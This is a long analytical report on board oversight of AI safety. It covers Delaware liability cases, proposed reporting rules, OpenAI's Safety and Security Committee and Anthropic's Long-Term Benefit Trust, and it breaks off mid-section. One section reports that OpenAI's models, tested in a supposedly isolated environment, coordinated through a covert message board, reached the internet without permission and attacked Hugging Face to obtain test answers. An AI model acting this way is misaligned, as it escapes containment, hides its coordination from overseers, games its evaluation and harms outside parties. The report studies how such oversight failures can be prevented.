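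Judges, however, have been reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging business risks. In 2009, the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight claim against Citigroup's directors after the bank lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages. The most instructive comparison for AI is SolarWinds, whose software Russian hackers used in 2020 to break into its customers' systems. Cybersecurity was central to its business, and shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed it for more than two years. The court still dismissed their claim in 2022. The directors had assigned the subject to committees, and the shareholders had not identified a law that the company itself had broken. By contrast, the suit over Facebook's privacy failures, which its directors settled in 2025, was about an alleged breach of a government order.

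An AI developer whose model helped criminals attack a hospital could be in a position much like that of SolarWinds, because the criminals would have broken the law but the company might not have. AI models also have no equivalent of the legal limit for bacteria in ice cream. Experts disagree about which test results show that a model is too dangerous to release, so directors who accepted management's reading of the results could plausibly say they had made an honest judgement.

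The company must also have suffered a loss. Zurn acknowledged that the main victims of the crashes were the dead and their families, but the lawsuit was about the billions of dollars that Boeing and its shareholders had lost. If an AI model injured strangers and the company went on growing, its shareholders would have little to recover.

A Delaware court would probably treat safety as mission critical at a company whose main business is advanced AI, at least where a statute imposes safety duties on the company. A board with no safety reporting would then be exposed to liability, but few leading developers are likely to lack such reporting. OpenAI has a safety committee, and under Anthropic's policy, directors receive risk reports. Their boards would be more exposed if directors received a clear warning in a report and knowingly did nothing. A board that held two meetings and commissioned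 a review could probably defend itself, even if the review came too late.

### What an AI developer's board should have on file

Directors of a founder-led AI company can learn much of what they need from the gaps in board oversight at Blue Bell and Boeing. One committee's charter should name the specific dangers it oversees, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, theft of the model, and a model that acts against its operators' instructions. A general reference to "risk" would repeat Boeing's mistake. At least one member should know enough about testing AI systems to question the results, and the committee should be able to hire its own experts.

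The committee should also receive safety reports on a fixed schedule, with one at least every quarter and another before each major release. The people who ran the tests should present the reports and spend part of each meeting with the committee without the chief executive. Each report should include the models' scores and what the testers could not establish. The Blue Bell board heard about the audit that went well, so the committee should also ask for every failed test since its last meeting.

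A schedule is too slow for an urgent problem, and OpenAI's conclusion about its Astra model in August 2026 came after only a few days of testing. The company should therefore have written rules on what staff must report to directors between meetings, and how quickly. A sensible rule might require a call to the committee's chair within 24 hours if:

- testers cannot rule out that a model has reached a danger threshold
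- someone steals or gains unauthorised access to a model
- an executive overrules the safety staff or shortens their tests
- the company misses a deadline in its safety policy or under a safety law.

The rule should use the words "cannot rule out" because, if staff had to report only confirmed dangers, an executive could delay a report by asking for one more test. It should also name the employee who decides whether to report and let her decide without the chief executive's approval.

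The minutes should record which documents the directors received, what they asked, what they decided and why, who disagreed, and when management must report back. Weil Gotshal advises boards to document their oversight of product safety in a form they can give to shareholders who demand records. Delaware's 2025 changes largely limit these shareholders to formal board papers, which makes the minutes even more important. In Boeing, the judge took silence in the records as evidence that the directors had done nothing, so leaving out detail can also be risky, even though some directors may worry that detailed minutes will give a future plaintiff proof that they saw a warning.

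Suppose the committee's minutes record that a new model came close to the company's threshold for cyberattacks, that two testers thought the test had understated the model's ability, and that the directors delayed the release for three weeks so that an outside laboratory could repeat the test. Those minutes would give the directors a strong defence, whatever happened later. A note that "management provided an update on AI safety" would be much less useful, because it could also describe a meeting at which nobody mentioned the testers' doubts.

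## OpenAI since 2025: a nonprofit board with power to stop a release

A committee of OpenAI's directors, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), oversees the safety of the company's models and can stop a release. The board formed the committee in May 2024, six months after Sam Altman's dismissal and return. According to OpenAI (2024), Altman was one of the four directors who led it, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. He has since left the committee, and it has gained the power to stop a release. That power is one of the terms on which the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025.

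### A minority stake with control of the board

OpenAI's nonprofit controlled a for-profit company that capped its investors' profits. In 2024, OpenAI planned to turn this company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing the plan that October and worked on the review with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

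State attorneys general supervise charities because a charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors for neglecting its purpose. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general can investigate whether a charity is carrying out its stated purposes, under a statute that the consumer group Public Citizen quoted when it urged state officials to intervene.

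OpenAI dropped its original plan under pressure from both offices. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the restructuring closed the Foundation had 26% of the company (worth about $130 billion), Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors had the rest. The Foundation will receive more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The Foundation's percentage has probably fallen since the restructuring, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. *Not For Private Gain* estimates that the stake could now be about 22%, worth around $190 billion.

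The Foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors comes from a special class of shares, Class N, and does not depend on that percentage. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) uses the word "sole" only for appointments, so other shareholders may also be able to remove a director, but the Foundation would choose the replacement. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or create most kinds of new shares with a vote on directors. Altman therefore cannot outvote the Foundation the way a founder with supervoting stock could. His power comes from his office and from the loyalty of staff and investors.

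### Safety decisions without regard to profit

Directors of a PBC usually balance several interests, but on safety and security issues OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Not For Private Gain regards this as the most important concession the attorneys general won. The rule protects cautious directors, because investors who lost money over a delay would struggle to argue that the board should have put their returns first.

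The rule gives less protection against directors who want to release a model. OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety or security issue, and different people could describe a release date as a commercial question or a safety question. A director may also sincerely believe that a faster release serves the mission, either because people will benefit from having a powerful model sooner or because the world is safer if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful competitors. A vote to release on those grounds would be hard to challenge, even if the director also expected the release to make money.

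### What the overseers may see

The California memorandum is the fuller public record of who is entitled to information. Delaware's statement of no objection has similar terms, according to Not For Private Gain, which compared the two paragraph by paragraph.

| Who | What they may see or attend | What the terms leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The SSC's chair | All meetings of the company's board and its committees; everything the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they receive about AI safety and security | Information that executives do not give the company's directors |
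| The Foundation | The company's staff, research, models and other resources, free of charge, as far as it reasonably needs them | Any automatic report of a test result or incident |
| The attorneys general | Regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders; 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker powers for itself | Notice of a dangerous test result, an incident or a planned release |
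| The public | A report at least once a year on progress toward the mission | Any required detail about safety decisions |

Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the SSC, attends the company's board meetings as an observer rather than a director, so he lacks a director's statutory right to inspect company records. His right under the memorandum depends on what the executives tell the company's board. If they leave out a failed test, he has no right under that clause to hear about it. The committee members who also sit on the company's board could demand the records if they suspected a gap.

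The Foundation's right to the company's resources may be more useful. The company must give the Foundation the employees and technical tools it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The SSC could presumably use this right to borrow engineers and have them repeat a test, without waiting for management to offer a second opinion.

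There is little sign that the Foundation has built a staff for such work. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and by early September Not For Private Gain had found no evidence of an employee dedicated to overseeing the company. When asked during Musk's lawsuit whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, replied that the PBC does the research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Directors can oversee safety without doing research, but part-time directors need someone working for them who can interpret the results.

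The attorneys general depend on OpenAI for information even more. In the memorandum, California's attorney general states that he is relying solely on the company's information and representations. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review the major changes that require 21 days' notice. Those terms do not limit his general power to investigate a charity.

### How a release reaches the committee

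Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on a model, and the chief executive or someone he designates then decides whether to go ahead. The Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and ask for reports. It can also order safety measures or stop the release, even if the model satisfies every threshold in the company's own rules.

It is less clear whether a release has to wait for the committee's consent. Under the memorandum, a contract between the Foundation and the company is to give the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI has not published the contract. The right is supposed to match the practice before the restructuring, but outsiders know little about that practice either.

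Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said it had also delayed models at other times by asking for more data before its "final review", and that he had met no resistance. The phrase "final review" suggests that the committee looks at models before their release. But Kolter did not explain in public what was wrong with the delayed models or how long they were held up, so the delays could have been anything from serious disputes to short waits for paperwork.

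Delaying a model is also easier than dismissing Altman, as the board did in 2023, because employees do not have to choose between him and the board when a committee postpones a release by two weeks.

But the committee depends on management's account throughout this process, because company employees run the tests and prepare the evidence the directors read. Kolter's requests for more data show that the committee can spot a gap in the papers it receives, though it would have more trouble spotting a test that nobody mentioned.

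### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Copies of the models, working as agents on separate tasks, used a shared software server to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. They then attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Not For Private Gain, drawing on OpenAI's published findings, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

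OpenAI had several chances to notice the danger. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. In late June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the server. The security team rebuilt it, which erased the message board, though the leaders of that response did not know the message board existed. OpenAI restarted the tests, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

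The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an automated alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own models, and the company connected them to the attack the next day.

When the SSC first heard about any of this is not public. In its 21 July announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new security controls and their effects, so the committee was receiving information within about two days of the alert. On 24 July, a spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with the committee's oversight, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the committee had heard about the forbidden internet access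 in May or the server crash in early July.

The committee's actions are not public either. OpenAI shut down the research model that had led the attack and paused some of the training of its newest models. Management may have decided on these steps alone, or the committee may have insisted on them. OpenAI's account of 26 August does not mention the committee. The technical report does, but only in describing the committee's general role and the company's "established safety governance processes".

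A review before each release would not have caught the problem, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack. The SSC's authority covers development as well as release, so it could have ordered the company to stop the tests, but it would have needed a report about a model that was not scheduled for release. Executives also cannot tell the committee what they do not know, and in early July the people leading the response had not heard what another team had seen in May.

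Some senior executives may have known more. On 29 September, The New York Times reported that two employees had warned top executives months earlier that OpenAI was not adequately monitoring new models during tests. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the article, which describes emails that the reporters had seen and a reply from executives that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could come out on time. The employees were anonymous, and the opening does not mention whether any director received the warning. If none did, the case would resemble that of Blue Bell's unreported listeria tests. Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI companies, called for OpenAI's management to be replaced and expected the board to do nothing.

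OpenAI has since changed how its staff respond to such warnings. Its monitoring systems now alert researchers and security engineers, who should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company is also writing a protocol that sets out which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a test. The technical report's outline of the protocol does not cover when to tell the SSC. This gap is surprising because the committee's power is of little use if directors hear about a danger only after it becomes a public scandal.

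The existing version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and does not mention the committee's power to halt a release. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and could close this gap in the new version.

Directors could also learn more from people who do not manage the company. In November, OpenAI began letting four outside research groups work on its premises to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The groups would help the SSC most if they could speak to it without an executive present. Employees could also inform directors. However, Forlini (2026) reported in October, in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that the company had fired safety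 staff involved in the Hugging Face investigation. Three of them published a letter in response to allegations about their dismissal, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. The reasons are disputed, but other employees may now be more reluctant to take a concern to a director.

### Nine people on both boards

The Foundation's board has 11 members, nine of whom are also directors of the company. The other two, Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, sit only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI says the boards overlap "to avoid fragmented governance". This has some merit, because directors who attend the company's meetings hear about the business first-hand. A wholly separate board would be more independent but would probably know less.

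The overlap would become a problem if the SSC stopped a release and the company's directors objected. The Foundation's board could settle the matter by replacing those directors or changing the committee, but nine of the 11 people voting would already be involved in the dispute. California's attorney general must receive advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not mention notice of a change in its members. Delaware's terms require notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover the removal of the committee's chair.

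Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so a company employee helps teach the directors how to put the mission before the company's interests.

Many of the directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, joined both boards in July 2026, and both of their companies are OpenAI customers. The OpenAI Foundation said they brought experience of leading global institutions. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors then on the Foundation's board, including Altman, Taylor and Adam D'Angelo, as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. A customer is not necessarily loyal to the chief executive and may well want safer products. But the company's board decides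 which directors count as independent, and it has not published its reasons.

### Why Christiano joined

The agreements gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano was appointed on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. Delaware asked for at least two directors who would not serve on the company's board, which OpenAI now has. But California's memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter, which could mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025. Taking such a person off the company's board would have reduced the number of directors who sit on both boards, which stayed at nine when Christiano was added.

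Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on how to make AI systems do what people intend. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and became an adviser at the US government body that tests advanced AI models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he keeps that job but will stay out of its model evaluations and any work there involving OpenAI. He is a member of the SSC and a non-voting observer on the company's board. The memorandum gives information rights to the committee's chair but not to a second observer, so the information Christiano receives depends on other agreements and on how far OpenAI cooperates.

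Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and described these figures as subjective beliefs. He thought AI might soon automate AI research, after which its abilities could increase very quickly. He joined because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion", for example by slowing development when necessary and sharing evidence about its safeguards.

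Christiano also wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify. His expertise makes it harder for executives to mislead the committee with an optimistic summary. But he has only one vote on a board of 11, and his reputation could reassure people about decisions he opposed in private.

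### The critics' report card

In the autumn of 2026, a campaign website, *OpenAI Report Card*, assessed the first year of the agreements. It concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", mainly because the two boards had almost the same members. It also criticised deals with companies in which OpenAI's leaders had a personal stake, such as a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, whose shareholders included Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to the site, Altman's stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion.

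The site's criticism on safety is less consistent. It accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission during the restructuring, but the California memorandum kept the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain, which is also critical of OpenAI, found no change to the mission since then. The site also lists four safety teams that it says OpenAI dissolved in about two years, though OpenAI denies disbanding one of them, the catastrophic-risk team.

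Jennings defended the settlement when she announced it, saying that it "requires primacy for safety and security" and that she and Bonta would continue to hold OpenAI to its responsibilities. OpenAI called it the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. Even Not For Private Gain, in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), judged it "a substantial improvement" on the original plan, but still considered it contrary to the charity's purpose. The attorneys general were comparing the outcome with a company free of nonprofit oversight, and by that standard they achieved a great deal.

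The critics have the stronger case on independence. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that, when the deal was announced, OpenAI did not answer a request for details of how it would protect the Foundation's independence. Kolter's two delays are the best public evidence that the committee uses its power, but they do not show what would happen if most directors disagreed with him. California's attorney general has since opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, according to the report card. The investigation could establish what the SSC knew and when, but its findings might not become public.

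### What a public offering could change

Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. The sale alone would not end the Foundation's control, because the Foundation can appoint directors for as long as it holds the Class N shares, and only its own board can decide to give them up. The attorneys general would get 21 days' notice before the Foundation agreed to a change of control or to weaker rights for those shares. The agreements do not give them a veto, so they would have to go to court to stop either change.

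Investors might press for such a change if the SSC delayed an important model. OpenAI's employees could also sell their shares more easily, so they would see the cost of a delay in the share price the same day. The nine directors who sit on both boards would have to weigh that pressure against the mission. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the SSC's contract will survive the offering.

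A public offering could also make the committee easier to assess. OpenAI would have to tell investors who controls the company and what could stop it from selling its products. It would probably have to disclose the main terms of the contract behind the SSC's approval right. Outsiders could then see whether the company needs the committee's consent before a release or can go ahead until the committee objects.

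## Anthropic: a trust that elects most directors and a founders' share with half the votes

Anthropic has had public shareholders since its share offering in November 2026, and OpenAI may have them from 2027. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) instead of a nonprofit parent. The trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, elect four of its seven directors. A separate company owned by seven co-founders casts 50.1% of the votes on most other questions. Anthropic changed these rules several times between 2023 and the offering, so older descriptions of the trust are often out of date.

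### Five classes of stock

A share normally gives its owner both a claim on a company's profits and a vote, but Anthropic has separated the two. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its public offering, describes five classes of common stock, of which the public could buy only Class A.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
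| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, at one vote a share | Yes |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

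The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the three board seats that the trust does not fill, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus. Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google held 13.4%, but their Class N shares give them no say in that vote. An unaffiliated buyer of Class N shares generally could vote them, because they would convert to Class A on sale. OpenAI's Class N shares, by contrast, let its nonprofit choose the directors.

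Delaware's definition of a controlling stockholder appears to fit both the trust, which elects most of the board, and the founders' company, which has a majority of the general vote. The trust's Class T share carries no vote on general matters, and the founders' Class F share can't be used to vote on the four seats the trust fills.

### How seven founders cast one vote

The members of the founders' company are Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, its president and the chair of its board; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of the members decides how to vote the Class F share, so any four can control it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member.

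If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. This should be rare, because seven founders cannot tie on a yes-or-no question unless someone abstains or has left. The other Class A shareholders could then decide the question, although the founders' own Class A shares also count. Each founder held about 240 million Class A shares in October 2026, worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Together the seven owned roughly a tenth of the company. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, under proxies that the charities cannot revoke, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

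Founders with ordinary supervoting stock lose votes when they sell or give away their shares. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and the Class F share lets them do so without losing control. Issuing more Class A shares does not dilute their control either.

The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at Anthropic for a period of 90 days. Until then, control of the share could fall to fewer people as founders leave. If only three remained, two of them could presumably cast 50.1% of the general vote.

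Once the Class F share is gone, Class A shareholders alone will decide the general vote. But Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. An investor might need several annual meetings to replace the directors outside the trust's control. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust should become more powerful as the founders leave.

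### A trust with a purpose instead of beneficiaries

The LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law. Its trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic pursue its mission, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, alongside profit. Most private trusts instead exist to benefit particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Three lawyers who helped design the LTBT explained in October 2023 that it would first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money (Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*). By February 2026 it had the right to elect four of seven.

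Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation (PBC), but investors who elect a PBC's directors can still replace those who put too much weight on the mission. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to have the right incentives when their decisions would affect people far beyond the company.

The company chose the first trustees. Serving trustees now choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, which their colleagues can renew without limit. Four of the five seats were filled at the time of the offering. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined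 in October 2026.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees have a few specific powers under the company's safety policy, such as approving the outside reviewers of its risk reports. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, however, they generally cannot order the company to hold back a dangerous model. They can only advise the company or replace the directors they elect with people who would vote to hold the model back.

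### What directors can demand and trustees can request

Anthropic's seven directors have a statutory right to company records, but the trustees' access rests mostly on an agreement with the company. As Morley and colleagues described it in 2023, the trustees may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding an expense that clearly exceeds the benefit to the trust.

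A request for the full results of a cyberattack test would seem to fit that purpose well. If the company disagreed, the trustees would be in a weaker position than OpenAI's Foundation, whose own board decides what it reasonably needs. But the trustees could respond to a refusal by electing directors who would demand the records under the statute or vote to hand them over.

Anthropic must also tell the trustees in advance about certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives two examples from the charter in force on 7 October 2026, before the offering: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. Advance notice gives the trustees time to ask their directors to intervene. Neither example would cover a failed safety test or an employee's warning. The trustees receive Anthropic's risk reports, but normally after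 executives have approved them.

The trust could also get information from its directors. Because the trust elects them through its own voting power, the Illumina ruling would probably let them brief the trustees unless an agreement or board policy prevented it. The trust may also have a stockholder's weaker right to inspect records.

On 7 October 2026, loops complained that neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public. Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements as exhibits on 26 October, Rijo reported. This answered much of the complaint, but the agreements cannot show how often the trustees ask for information or what happens when they do. The trustees could report this in Anthropic's annual public benefit report, since the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with a commentary from the trust.

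### Two committees and an exemption

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In late October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust had elected both. Blue Bell's board had no safety committee before its listeria outbreak, and Narasimhan has worked for years in an industry where regulators can block a product from sale. But Anthropic's committee has only two members, and one of them also runs a very large company. The committee may also need the full board's support to overrule the executives who approve Anthropic's risk assessments.

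The nominating and governance committee would normally consist of independent directors. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, makes an exception for a "controlled company", in which one person, group or company has more than half the votes for electing directors. Such a company still needs an independent audit committee, but it does not need independent committees for nominations and executive pay, or a board with a majority of independent directors.

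Nasdaq designed this exemption for companies with a dominant owner, who could replace the directors anyway. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, according to KSL's report, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. The trust was meant to make the board more independent of management, but it has allowed an executive to join a committee that usually excludes executives.

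Because the trust has to notify her committee, she hears about new trustees before they take office, but her seat does not let her choose the trust's directors. In 2023, the trustees also had to consult the directors and the chief executive about new trustees. Consultation can help the trustees judge whether a candidate is suitable, but it also gives executives a chance to argue against someone who might supervise them too closely.

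As chair of the board, Daniela Amodei may also influence its agenda and papers. Reed Hastings, a Netflix co-founder whom the trust elected to the board, is the lead independent director. If he could put subjects on the agenda and ask staff for papers himself, the directors would depend less on the two Amodeis.

### If the board wanted a new chief executive

If the directors elected by the trust discovered that Dario Amodei had given them a false account of a model's safety tests, they could dismiss him without the founders' help. A majority of the board can remove a chief executive, and the trust elects four of the seven directors.

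All four seats would have to be full, however. Jay Kreps, a director elected by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left the board with three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. If each group had voted together, the vote on the motion to dismiss Amodei would have been tied. The charter in force then let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, which he plainly would in a vote on his own job, so the motion would have failed. According to Zinner, filling one of the trust's four seats takes an additional approval, which could make a vacancy last longer.

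If the motion passed, Amodei would lose his job but keep his board seat. That seat depends on the general vote, in which the founders have a majority. He could still attend board meetings and ask for company records, and his successor would report to a board that included Amodei and his sister.

The founders could not retaliate by voting out the trust's directors, because only the trust can remove them without cause. They might instead try to change the company's bylaws. Delaware law allows stockholders to amend bylaws, and a bylaw can require more than a simple majority of directors for a particular decision. If a bylaw required five directors to approve dismissing the chief executive, the trust's four directors could not do it alone. A carefully written charter would prevent this, so the trust's power depends on the details of Anthropic's charter as well as on the number of seats the trust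 fills.

The staff would be harder to deal with than the vote, as OpenAI's board found in 2023. Seven co-founders could have even more influence over employees than one chief executive. Rijo reported that Anthropic's employees would lose their Class E shares if they joined a rival, but those shares have no financial value, so the rule would not discourage many of them. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing power and develop their own AI models, could each offer jobs to people who left.

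Anthropic's directors would have some advantages over OpenAI's. They could consult the trustees before acting, and the trustees could publicly confirm their support for the decision. The safety and risk committee could use its own lawyers to collect the evidence. If a director elected by the trust refused to act on clear evidence, the trustees could replace that director. These advantages would not help much if the directors surprised the staff with a decision they could not explain.

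### If the founders wanted a new trust

If the founders decided that the trustees were too cautious and were harming the company, they could not dismiss the trustees or vote on their successors. To change or end the trust, they would need to use a procedure in Anthropic's charter or the trust agreement, and those procedures have changed over time.

| Date | What someone might want to do | Consent needed |
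|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Make a major change to the trust or its rights | The trustees and stockholders; or the trustees and directors, until the trust could elect a majority of the board; or a supermajority of stockholders without the trustees |
| An earlier charter, since replaced | Amend the charter's rules on the trust | At least 75% of the board, plus a special stockholder vote |
| 7 October 2026 | Convert the trust's share into ordinary stock | The trust, plus a supermajority of several classes of stock |
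| Since the November 2026 offering | Overrule the trust | The founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz |

The first row comes from Morley and colleagues, who wrote that the required supermajority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. The 75% rule comes from *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong post about the earlier charter. On a seven-member board, the rule would have required six votes, including at least three from the trust's four directors. By October 2026, loops could find nothing in the charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and assumed that any such rule was in the trust agreement.

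The last row is the most important for the founders. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic through their Class F share and that, with the employees, they can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz blogs as thezvi and also wrote about Altman's dismissal. His summary does not give the size of the vote required. The charter and trust agreement that Anthropic has filed set that threshold. If he is right, the Class E shares could decide a dispute between the founders and the trust, although employees vote on little else.

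Employees would be an unusual safeguard. Many joined Anthropic because of its mission, and they know more about its models than any outside investor. But they would be judging a dispute between their own bosses and trustees they may never have met, and they own stock that could lose value if the trust delayed a product. The 2023 revolt at OpenAI suggests that staff will tend to support their leaders, especially if the trustees cannot explain their reasons because the evidence is confidential. Still, the founders would have to persuade thousands of people, some of whom would probably talk to the press, and that should deter them from trying to remove the trustees over a minor disagreement.

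Anthropic considered what would happen if someone not bound by its mission replaced the trust as holder of the Class T share. According to KSL's report, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit. But the new holder would choose the directors who decided what those provisions required.

### The founders as a shield against investors

Before the offering, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to help protect the founders from pressure by outside shareholders. Anthropic later wrote in its filing that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The argument is that new shareholders will mostly want higher profits, while the founders started the company because they worried about AI's dangers and have promised to give away most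 of their wealth, so they would be more likely than investors to accept the loss if safety required Anthropic to delay a profitable model.

This risk is real. Anthropic had about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the 12 months after September 2026, and about $900 billion in total over a much longer period, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. A long delay would therefore be expensive, and many shareholders would object.

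It is less obvious why the founders need half the votes when the trust already elects most of the board. Even without the founders' share, outside shareholders could have elected at most three of the seven directors. Delaware law generally requires the board to approve a merger before shareholders vote, so the trust's directors could have blocked a sale of the company.

The old rule let a supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Under the new structure, no supermajority of the general vote is possible without the founders. If any version of the old rule still applies, the founders' Class F share protects the trust from investors, but it also makes the founders' support the most valuable asset for anyone trying to end the trust.

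This protection works only as long as the founders want it to, because nothing in the Class F share requires them to vote for caution. Each of them owned stock worth about $20 billion at the time of the offering. They may also believe that Anthropic has to release powerful models quickly to influence the rest of the industry. Mowshowitz noted that the company described its core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and warned that rivals would beat it if this failed. A founder who believed this could see a delay as a threat to the mission.

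The founders' votes also do not protect Anthropic from its suppliers, which could use their contracts to put pressure on the company without holding any votes. Zinner describes contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. He found no evidence that a supplier had used these rights to pressure the company.

### Doubts about the trust

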